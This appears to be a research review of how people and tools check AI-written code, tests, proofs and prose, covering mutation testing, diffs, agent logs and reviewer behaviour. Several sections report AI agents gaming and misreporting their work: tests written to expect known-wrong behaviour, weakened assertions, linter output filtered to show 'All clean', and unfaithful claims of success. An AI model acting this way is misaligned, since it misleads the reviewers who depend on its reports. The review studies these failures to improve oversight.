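Coding agents often write dozens or hundreds of tests at once, too many for most people to judge by reading. Mutation testing offers an automatic measure. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus or a number with zero, and runs the tests on each changed copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have "killed" that mutant:

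mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants that can run

Suppose a tool makes three mutants of the library script. One subtracts the monthly visits instead of adding them, one skips the last row, and one starts counting from 1 instead of 0. A test that only requires the total to be above zero kills the subtracting mutant but misses the other two, so it scores one third. A test that requires exactly 60,000 kills all three and scores 100%, although 60,000 is the wrong total. A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behavior, whether or not that behavior is correct.

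The score also has no fixed scale. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (Leith, 2026) cites research showing that the score is only weakly linked to finding real bugs when the test sets compared are the same size. Sets with higher scores still tend to be somewhat better than others of their size, so the score is more useful for comparing tests than for deciding whether a program has enough.

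### How good AI-written tests are

*Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,232 test-related commits (saved sets of changes) and found that AI agents had written 16.4% of those that added tests. The agents' tests increased code coverage about as much as human-written tests did.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The researchers, from the company Code Metal, removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three coding agents write new ones. They also replaced every function with one that does nothing. A test that still passes is vacuous, meaning that it checks nothing about what the function does.

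| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score | Vacuous tests | Lines of code covered per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 0.82 | 13.5% | 2.2 |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 0.78 | 12.3% | 3.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.72 | 8.1% | 11.6 |
| People | 0.63 | 10.7% | 8.5 |

Tests written by all three agents had higher mutation scores than the human tests. Much of the advantage came from writing more tests, especially for Claude Code, whose tests each covered little code. The lead was also smaller in larger projects, and in the largest ones, of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex only matched the human tests. The agents did worse when translating existing C++ tests into Rust, where the translated tests killed fewer mutants than the originals in 55% of projects.

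Pasternak and colleagues also read the reasoning traces from 675 Codex runs. In 11.1% of them, the finished tests contained a bad expected result. In some of these cases, the model had identified the program's behaviour as wrong but wrote a test that expected it anyway. In others, it weakened an assertion until it no longer checked the intended property. In 55.7% of runs, the traces showed no attempt to measure coverage, so the agent had no data on which code its passing tests had missed.

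Leith compared individual tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human-written ones from two large Python projects, Django and Pandas. Claude had written its tests while building a tool for Leith over several weeks, mostly deciding for itself when to add one. For each test, Leith undid the program change that came with it and checked whether the test then failed. It did for 96.6% of Claude's tests, 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of those from Pandas. Mutation testing also showed no sign that Claude's tests were weaker.

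A test can look right and still fail to check what it was written to check. Claude wrote a test to confirm that a search tries an exact match before a partial one, but the test data contained only one item, which both searches would find. The test still passed after Leith deleted the exact search.

Leith's evidence comes mainly from one tool and one family of models. Undoing a change also doesn't show whether the change was correct, because a test that confirms a mistake will fail when the mistake is undone. If the change created a new function, the test fails because the function no longer exists.

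*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results in 204,673 test files from open-source projects. Agents tried nearly twice as many kinds of unusual input as humans did, such as zero, an empty list or a missing value. But their tests more often contained random numbers or read files from disk, which can make a test pass on one run and fail on the next. Jhanglani and colleagues counted patterns in the code without running the tests, and their software could not read one of the most common styles of Python assertion. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot directly compare how strict human and AI assertions are.

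The age of the models explains some of the disagreement. Leith cites a 2024 study in which fewer than a quarter of the tests GPT-3.5 wrote ran and passed. Leith also examined an open-source project in which 10.3% of tests from Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% from later Claude models.

Pasternak and Leith measured whether tests detect changes to a program, while Konstantinou and colleagues measured whether tests detect that a program was wrong from the start. A test can do the first without doing the second, as the library test that expects 60,000 shows. Someone deciding whether to accept new AI-written code mostly needs tests that do the second. Konstantinou's models were weaker than the agents in Pasternak's comparison, so current agents may be better at writing such tests, but the wrong expected results in the Codex runs suggest that the problem remains.

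### Machine-checked proofs

A test covers chosen inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes the claim and the argument in a formal language such as Lean. A checking program then confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. If the checker accepts the proof, the reader doesn't need to follow the argument, even if an AI system wrote it and it runs to thousands of lines. So the legibility problem that Kirchner and colleagues found in AI-written maths solutions matters much less here.

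The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant, including the definitions and assumptions behind it, since familiar symbols can have unfamiliar meanings. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 50,000 − 54,000 equals 0. If somebody subtracted the library's 2025 visits from its 2024 visits, Lean would accept a proof that the difference is 0.

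One of the assertions that Kaufman and colleagues used shows how badly a statement can fail to capture what a function should do. The function should return true if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and false otherwise. The model's assertion was, in effect, that if the function returns true, the list contains two unequal numbers that are closer together than the threshold.

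Suppose someone used this as the formal statement and asked for a proof that a program satisfies it. A program that always returns false would satisfy it, because the statement requires nothing when the answer is false. The proof would take a line or two, and the checker would rightly accept it. A correct program could not satisfy the statement. Given the list 1, 1 and a threshold of 0.5, it returns true because the two numbers are equal, but the statement requires two unequal numbers.

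A faithful statement would require the function to return true exactly when numbers at two different positions in the list differ by less than the threshold. The reader has to check one sentence instead of a whole proof, and could expose both errors by trying the statement on a few small lists. But in Kaufman's experiment, only 17.6% of the programmers who judged the faulty version recognised that it was wrong.

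## Structured diffs and records of what an agent did

A diff saves reading. If an agent changes 30 lines of a 20,000-line program, the reader can start with those 30. But a diff doesn't test the new lines, so the reader still has to decide whether they are right.

### Line diffs and tree diffs

Most diff tools compare files line by line. They look for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of lines that appears in both versions in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. The tool treats those lines as unchanged and marks every other old line as deleted and every other new line as added. If the old version has *m* lines, the new one has *n* and the common subsequence has *k*, then

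marked lines = *m* + *n* − 2*k*

A program finds *k* by working through the two files from the top. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first *i* old lines and the first *j* new lines. If old line *i* and new line *j* are identical, *L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1. Otherwise, *L*(*i*, *j*) is the larger of *L*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *L*(*i*, *j* − 1).

Suppose the library script has two functions, and an agent renames `total` to `yearly_total` and moves it below `busiest`. It changes nothing else. The line diff looks like this, with a minus for deleted lines and a plus for added ones:

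```
-def total(rows):
-    visits = 0
-    for row in rows:
-        visits += row.count
-    return visits
 def busiest(rows):
     best = rows[0]
     for row in rows:
         if row.count > best.count:
             best = row
     return best.month
+def yearly_total(rows):
+    visits = 0
+    for row in rows:
+        visits += row.count
+    return visits
```

Each version has 11 lines, and the longest common subsequence is the six lines of `busiest`, so the diff marks 11 + 11 − 12 = 10 lines. Only a name and a position have changed, but the reader has to compare the two blocks to see that. If the agent had also changed `+=` to `=`, the function would return only the last month's visits, and the diff would still mark ten lines in the same places.

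A tree diff compares the structure of the code. The tool parses each version into a syntax tree, in which the file contains functions and each function contains a name, its inputs and its statements. It then pairs up the parts that are the same or nearly the same in both trees and lists the steps that turn one tree into the other. Here there are two:

1. Rename `total` to `yearly_total`.
2. Move the function from first to second place.

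A change from `+=` to `=` would appear as a third step and would be hard to miss. But the tool needs a parser for the programming language, and it may match old code with the wrong new code when an agent has rewritten a lot of it.

No controlled study seems to have compared how many errors people catch when they see the same AI-written change as a line diff and as a tree diff. The closest evidence is *Rasoi* (2026), which presents a tool that draws the structural changes an agent has made. Twelve regular users of coding agents tried it for seven days and described their experience each day. They used it to locate changes, compare versions and trace bugs, but the study did not measure how many errors they found.

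### What a diff leaves out

A diff does not show unchanged code that depends on the change. If another script still calls `total`, that script will now crash, but it does not appear in the diff above. A diff also does not show edits that the agent should have made but missed. When the agent corrects 60,000 visits to 54,000 in the library report, the diff looks complete even if a chart caption three pages later still gives the old figure.

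Both problems occur in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page still requested 100 results, which overrode the new default. In another, an agent was asked to add a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. It updated one form and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still used plain text boxes. In both cases the edits were real, and a reader would have had to look beyond them to find the problem.

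### Splitting and ordering large changes

Programmers usually propose changes in a pull request, a set of edits that other people can review before the project accepts it. An agent can put hundreds of edits into one pull request, and grouping them by kind lets the reader check some more closely than others. The library change could be split into the renamed and moved function, the new line that drops repeated rows, and the corrected report. The reader could skim the rename and move and spend most of the time on the new line, which could delete real data if two branches reported the same figures.

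Splitting a change into parts works only if each part matches its label. A reader can use a tree diff to confirm that a part labeled "rename only" contains only renames and moves. The reader still has to consider how the parts work together, because each can look harmless on its own.

Review tools often list changed files alphabetically, so a reader may see code that uses a new function before seeing the function itself. Starting with the edit that the others depend on avoids this.

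*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites research from before coding agents which found that a change's size, spread across files and presentation affect how many defects reviewers find. No experiment appears to have compared how people review the same agent-written change whole and split, or in two different orders. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect code revisions when the code was more complex. Splitting a change into simpler pieces might therefore help, but the experiment did not test this.

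### Tracked changes in prose

A chatbot asked to improve an email usually returns a whole new version, and the author has to work out what changed. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 64 professionals in which 17% said they copied the entire new version.

Their tool, InkSync, makes the model return a list of edits instead, each pairing a piece of the original text with its replacement. The tool discards an edit if the original text is not in the document. It compares the remaining pairs word by word, colours the inserted and deleted words, and lets the author accept or dismiss each edit. Because the model can change the document only through these edits, it cannot rewrite other sentences without the author seeing the change.

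Laban and colleagues compared this display with an ordinary chat window in an experiment in which 52 people each edited three sales emails using three of six interfaces. People with tracked edits found the suggestions easier to use (4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the chat window) and edited faster. They left slightly fewer language mistakes in their emails and added slightly more personal recommendations, but neither difference was significant. The experiment did not test whether tracked edits helped people notice false statements.

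A second experiment compared tracked edits with and without warnings. Thirty-five people edited emails about trips, and the researchers told the model to include subtle factual errors in every other reply. The version with warnings showed one on each edit that added new information, and had a button that suggested web searches for checking it.

| Version | Inaccurate edits suggested per email | Inaccurate edits accepted | Share kept out |
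|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked edits only | 3.0 | 2.3 | 23.4% |
| Tracked edits, warnings and searches | 3.1 | 1.7 | 43.5% |

People who could see each edit clearly still accepted more than three-quarters of the false ones, and over half when they also had warnings. Each check took an average of 44 seconds. Participants seem always to have used the plain version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Laban and colleagues do not report how many accurate edits people rejected, so it is unclear whether the warnings also made them dismiss good suggestions.

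In a final task, participants audited an email somebody had already edited, with all the AI-written text highlighted. When the editor had used warnings, the editor and auditor together kept out or flagged 73% of the inaccurate edits.

### Generated change summaries

Many tools summarize changes, and coding agents usually describe their own pull requests. A summary can give the purpose of a change, which a diff cannot, and show the reader where to start. But it is also a model-written explanation, and in several of the chatbot experiments such explanations led people to accept more wrong answers.

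*Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (2024) examined GitHub's Copilot for Pull Requests, which writes summaries and lists of changes with links to the code. Pull requests that used it spent 19.3 fewer hours in review on average and were 1.57 times as likely to be merged. But developers chose when to use the tool, and they may have used it on simpler changes. Approval would also be faster and more frequent if the summaries only reassured reviewers. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that counts the errors people catch with and without a generated summary.

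Agents' pull request descriptions generally match the changes as a whole. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) measured how similar pull request descriptions were in meaning to their commit messages, and scored agents at 0.86 and people at 0.88. A high score is only weak evidence that each statement is accurate, because a description with one false sentence can still score high.

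Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for bad mismatches in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of files it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task:

score = 0.3 × length + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

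406 descriptions (1.7%) scored below the cut-off of 0.61, with the share ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. When Gong and colleagues checked the method against 600 descriptions they had read themselves, it found only 55% of the bad mismatches, so 1.7% is probably too low. Of the 432 partly or badly mismatched descriptions they classified, 45% claimed a change that the agent had not made, and 22% left out significant changes.

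Projects accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with badly mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, but many of the mismatched pull requests were probably unfinished. More than half came from Copilot, and projects accepted 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

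### Captured records and written accounts

Coding agents also attach records of their work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plan and report, which the model wrote, from the log of the actions it carried out. The same distinction applies to anything else an agent may attach.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
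| Command log | The tool saves each command and its output | What the agent ran | Whether those commands test the claim |
| Test output | The test program prints it | Which tests passed | Whether the tests are sound, and whether the code changed afterwards |
| Screenshot | A browser or other program captures it | How one screen looked at one moment | Other screens, and what happens when someone clicks |
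| Plan | The model writes it | What the agent intended | Whether the agent did it |
| Final report | The model writes it | What the agent claims to have done | Whether each claim is true |

The model still influences the captured records because it chooses what to run and what to keep. An agent in Yang and colleagues' study ran a program that checks code for errors but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear when there are errors.

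A genuine record can also come from the wrong version. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the result listed an older version, and the new one had not started running. A screenshot taken before the last edit could mislead in the same way. Screenshots are probably easier to check than logs, especially for people who don't program, but no experiment seems to have tested how well they help people catch errors.

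### How often agents' reports are wrong

Comparing reports with logs reveals far more problems than comparing descriptions with diffs. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports, each from a different session, against the earlier conversation and log, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not support it, so some of these claims may have been true. Their figures for an automatic detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful.

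They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69%, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent combined two versions of some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project. Sorting out a challenged claim took users an average of 4.3 more messages. The agent's part took a median of 5.6 minutes, but a few much longer cases raised the average to 12.7.

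Error rates also depend on what kind of statement the agent makes. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, analysed the development of a 21,000-line program written entirely by Claude. Claude's statements were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact and 79.4% accurate when it proposed a design fix. Roughly one response in four or five contained an error. The study covered one project with one user, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

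Agents' reports of their own work seem more reliable when they admit failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested how well coding agents could build other agents. The records did not support nine of the agents' reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. If this pattern holds generally, readers should spend most of their checking time on claims of success.

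*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, found that problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of the remaining problems.

Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues' detector compares each claim in a report with the log and gives its evidence. It caught 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%. The researchers did not test whether the detector helps people judge reports.

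### Do logs help reviewers?

Agents' logs can be very long. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that displays a log as a branching diagram of steps. In a test, 20 people saw ten extracts from real sessions, half as diagrams and half as ordinary text logs, and answered a multiple-choice question about each. The questions covered what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. People answered 95% of questions correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the text, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. However, they did not have to decide whether to accept the agent's code, and someone could understand what an agent did and still miss a fault in the result.

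Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether logs help AI reviewers find faults in 339 agent-written programs. To score the reviewers, the researchers had a model compare each program with a reference solution and list the problems, 882 in all.

| What the AI reviewer had besides the code and diff | Listed problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.0% |
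| The full log | 25.9% |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.0% |
| The full log, which it first turned into a list of questions with evidence | 30.4% |

The reviewers opened only about 10% of the text in the full logs, which may be why the shorter messages helped more. Reviewers who had only the diff did not see the user's original request, so some of the gain may have come from knowing what the user wanted.

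An agent's account of its work can be useful even when it is wrong, because it gives a reviewer specific claims to check. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an agent adding a new way to convert data wrote that developers' custom conversion rules would still apply. The AI reviewer tested this claim and found that the new code ignored those rules.

### How people review agents' pull requests

Large counts of review activity can mislead. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests had no recorded review and that a person took part in reviewing only about 16%. But many of the agents' pull requests came from projects with no comparable human-written ones. In projects with both, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

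The comments differed more. About 34% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI agent or another automatic tool, compared with about 6% on human-written pull requests. The remaining comments included brief remarks such as "thanks", so even their share overstates how often people examined the code.

Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests accepted in mid-2025 had no human review, but that by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written ones. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Independent review looks more common for agents' work than for human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common if the developer counts as the author.

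Reviewers say they are stricter with pull requests from AI agents than with those from people. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 43.9% said they would block an agent's pull request if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For agents' pull requests, more respondents also wanted to think through the critical cases themselves (55.2% against 28.5%), and fewer considered test coverage sufficient evidence. The same people may act differently when they have many pull requests to review.

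Judging the attached evidence is difficult even for people who set out to do it. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) had two people rate whether 25 pull requests contained evidence that matched the change, and the two agreed only weakly. An AI judge rated agents' pull requests as better supported than human-written ones. They also checked for tests using a fixed rule that did not depend on the wording of the description. After adjusting for size, linked issues and included tests, they found no clear difference between agents and people on this check. They conclude that the AI judge's ratings depended partly on how the pull requests were presented.

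Only a few experiments have measured what reviewers do with AI-written code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and fix bugs in code from GitHub Copilot. The half who knew Copilot had written it did better but reported a heavier mental load. Singh and colleagues found no significant effect of labelling code as AI-written, so a label may prompt more careful checking only in some settings.

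*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which an AI system wrote patches to address reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw these patches spent 5.5% longer looking at the change, partly because they felt responsible for checking the patch as well. Showing the patch only to the author, and collapsing it for the reviewer, eliminated the extra time. The trial measured time, so it does not show whether the extra checking caught any errors.

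## How far the experiments carry over to real work

Most of the experiments were single short sessions in which a third or half of the AI's answers were deliberately wrong. At work, people check output that is right much more often, and they do it for months alongside other tasks. Some of these differences make checking aids look more useful in experiments than they would be at work, and others make them look less useful.

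### If only 3% of answers are wrong

Researchers plant errors partly because studying natural ones takes so many judgments. If 3% of answers are wrong, 25 people have to judge about 133 answers each to see 100 wrong ones between them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, planned to study natural errors as well as planted ones, but a small Claude model drafted 140 briefs from company filings without making an error. That result shows only, with 95% confidence, that the model's error rate was below 2.1%.

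In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 30% of the answers were wrong. The table applies the detection and correct-acceptance rates derived from that experiment to 1,000 answers, of which 30 (3%) are wrong.

| Support | Wrong answers missed | Right answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 8 | 89 | 20% |
| Three passages | 6 | 154 | 14% |
| Model's explanation | 18 | 19 | 39% |
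| None (accepting everything unread) | 30 | 0 | – |

At the experiment's error rate, 69% of the answers rejected by people with passages would have been wrong. Here, where 3% of answers are wrong, they would reject about 178 answers, of which 24 would be wrong. Accepting every answer unread would be right 97% of the time, more often than any of the three groups (90%, 84% and 96%).

An aid's value also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Lijo suggests dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. Explanations saved about 20 seconds per judgement compared with the full article. That comes to 3.4 minutes saved per extra missed error when 30% of answers are wrong, and 34 minutes when 3% are wrong. If a missed error takes 15 minutes to fix, explanations would waste time in the first case and save it in the second. These figures are approximate because the reported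 times cover only correct judgements.

### Detection when errors are rare

The table assumes that people would keep catching the same share of errors, but research on inspection suggests they would not. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

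*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity, or how well they could tell targets from everything else, did not change significantly. The increase in reluctance was about as large for professionals as for novices.

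The same distinction can be applied to checking. If *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then

sensitivity = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(share of right answers rejected)

Sensitivity was roughly 2.0 for Irons and colleagues' group with the full article, 1.9 for the group with passages and 1.8 for the group with explanations. The groups were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the support mainly changed how readily they rejected an answer. If rare errors made people with the full article as reluctant to reject answers as the explanation group, they would reject 2% of right answers instead of 9%. With the same sensitivity, they would detect about 46% of the errors instead of 74%, missing 16 of the 30 instead of 8. These calculations use group averages, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

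People checking AI output may not shift as far as participants in the experiments did. Caruso and colleagues found a smaller shift when participants were not told after every trial whether they were right, and checkers at work seldom find out that quickly. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and people began to count borderline items as targets. Scanning a long report for one false sentence resembles searching an image, but judging short answers one by one is closer to sorting. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals published fewer weak results.

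Adding a second or third checker may not reduce the number of missed errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed such a cell, students missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students missed more. If each person is more likely than not to miss an error, a majority vote is even more likely to miss it.

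Training people on more frequent errors helped. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some images with known answers. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. People missed fewer cancerous cells when these made up half of the feedback images instead of a fifth. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports a similar result. Of seven remedies tested, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. A team reviewing AI output could mix known errors into its queue in the same way, but both results come from experiments with images.

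Catching a smaller share of errors can also be sensible. In Lijo's model of checking, a reader who wants to lose as little time as possible, including time spent later on missed errors, should let errors through at a fixed rate:

rate let through = minutes to find an error ÷ (minutes a missed error costs − minutes to repair a found one)

Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. If 30% of drafts are wrong, the reader should check each for about 18 minutes and will catch 97% of the errors. If 3% are wrong, the reader should check each for about 6 minutes and will catch 72%. In both cases, 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error.

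This works only if the reader knows the AI's error rate, and people's expectations vary. In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 20% of respondents thought that generative AI never or rarely makes mistakes, while 70% thought it makes them at least sometimes. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. People may react differently, but paid participants who encounter an error in every second or third answer have good reason to stay alert.

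### Planted errors and older models

Planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Lijo cites research showing that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. In his own experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors in which he had substituted another company's figure, because the substitution left the same number in the draft twice. Its detection rates for the other kinds of error ranged from 44% to 67%.

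By contrast, Irons and colleagues edited their wrong answers to look like the right ones, which removed clues that a natural error might leave. An explanation that contradicts itself, as some did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, is one such clue. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public used a chatbot on ten medical scenarios and encountered whatever errors it made. This avoided the problem of artificial errors, but the experiment did not test a checking aid.

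Many of the answers and explanations came from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small open models, which are weaker than those in use now. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A stronger model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain are probably harder to notice, and its explanation of a wrong answer may be more convincing. A stronger model may also be more likely to find its mistake while explaining the answer. An experiment that gave readers the same kind of aid from an older model and a newer one could separate these effects.

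### Who takes part and who stays in

Online participants and students usually know less about the subject than the people who check AI output at work, and lose nothing if an error gets through. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators would be less inclined to accept a model's explanations.

Expertise has not always helped. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. In *AI Knows Best* (2025), people used AI to judge whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect by itself, and neither of the two kinds of explanation significantly improved performance. In most conditions, people with AI help scored below the 80% that the AI scored alone.

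Researchers can also exclude the people who behave most like ordinary users. Irons and colleagues dropped articles on which participants had mostly ignored the support, as well as those finished in under 30 seconds, and replaced anyone who had two of their three articles dropped. Such exclusions hide how many people do not use an aid.

The difference can be large. Suppose an aid raises the detection rate from 40% to 80% when people open it. If they open it for 26% of answers, as Kim and colleagues' online participants did with sources, the rate rises only to about 50%. If they open it for 1%, the rate hardly changes. People who open an aid mainly when an answer looks wrong would do better, because they would check the answers that most need it. The exclusions probably exaggerate the benefit of links and passages more than that of explanations that appear automatically beside the answer.

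### Small groups, short sessions and ratings

Groups of 25 to 50 people can reveal only large effects. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people each of two groups needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (difference in standard deviations)²

With 25 people in each group, an experiment can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. With 50 in each group, the difference still has to be nearly 0.6. A much smaller difference reaches significance only when chance exaggerates it, so small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it. When they find nothing, a modest effect may still exist. Experiments in which each person tries every version need fewer people.

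Sessions are also too short to show habits forming. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people did six practice trials and 20 real ones, and most finished within 20 minutes. After months of good answers, some people may stop opening the sources, and others may learn where the AI tends to fail. Studies of people supervising automated equipment offer some evidence for the first possibility. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people noticed fewer failures when a system was more reliable, and describes complacency in experts as well as novices.

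Usefulness ratings are easier to collect than detection rates, but they can mislead. The explanation group in Irons and colleagues' experiment rated its support the most useful (4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for passages and 4.1 for the full article) but caught the fewest errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages, although the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

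Counting only the wrong answers people accept can miss other harms, such as when people reject worthwhile proposals. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people screened proposals with AI advice. Written explanations made them especially likely to follow advice to reject proposals, including some that an expert panel thought should go forward.

### What the meta-analyses found

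Combining many experiments in a meta-analysis makes up for small groups but not for flaws the experiments share. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss relative to the better of the two disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

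People working with the AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were the stronger of the two, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. As models overtake people on more tasks, checkers may therefore find it harder to improve on the AI's answers.

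In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) examined 27 articles and found that adding an explanation to an AI's answer improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, a random person with explanations would score higher than a random person without them about 52.5% of the time. By the rule above, a single experiment would need about 2,000 people per group to detect an effect this small.

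Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, partly on whether the researchers had excluded participants after assigning them to groups. Explanations seemed to help less in the more rigorous studies. The gain was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05, which was not significant, in those at low risk.

Neither meta-analysis tests the aids that chatbots and coding agents now attach to their output. The explanations Haag studied mostly showed which inputs had influenced a prediction, or what change would have reversed it. Vaccaro and colleagues compared overall performance, which can hide a change in how often people detect AI errors.

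The chance to learn from mistakes may matter more than the explanation itself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection. The typical study had one session, 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the true effect could easily be zero.

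Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and none compared people with and without it, so other features of those studies may account for the difference. If feedback is the cause, experiments without it may underestimate how much explanations help people who later learn which answers were wrong, such as programmers whose code fails. This would apply less to readers who never find out.

### Evidence from people at work

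Studies have tested AI help on realistic professional work, but usually without isolating the effect of a checking aid. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the research group METR, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools while experienced open-source developers worked on real issues. The developers took 19% longer with AI. Lijo's reanalysis of the 246 issues puts the slowdown at 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the times. Because each developer did each issue only once, the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them. The trial timed work with all the tools' features together, so it cannot show what any one feature contributed.

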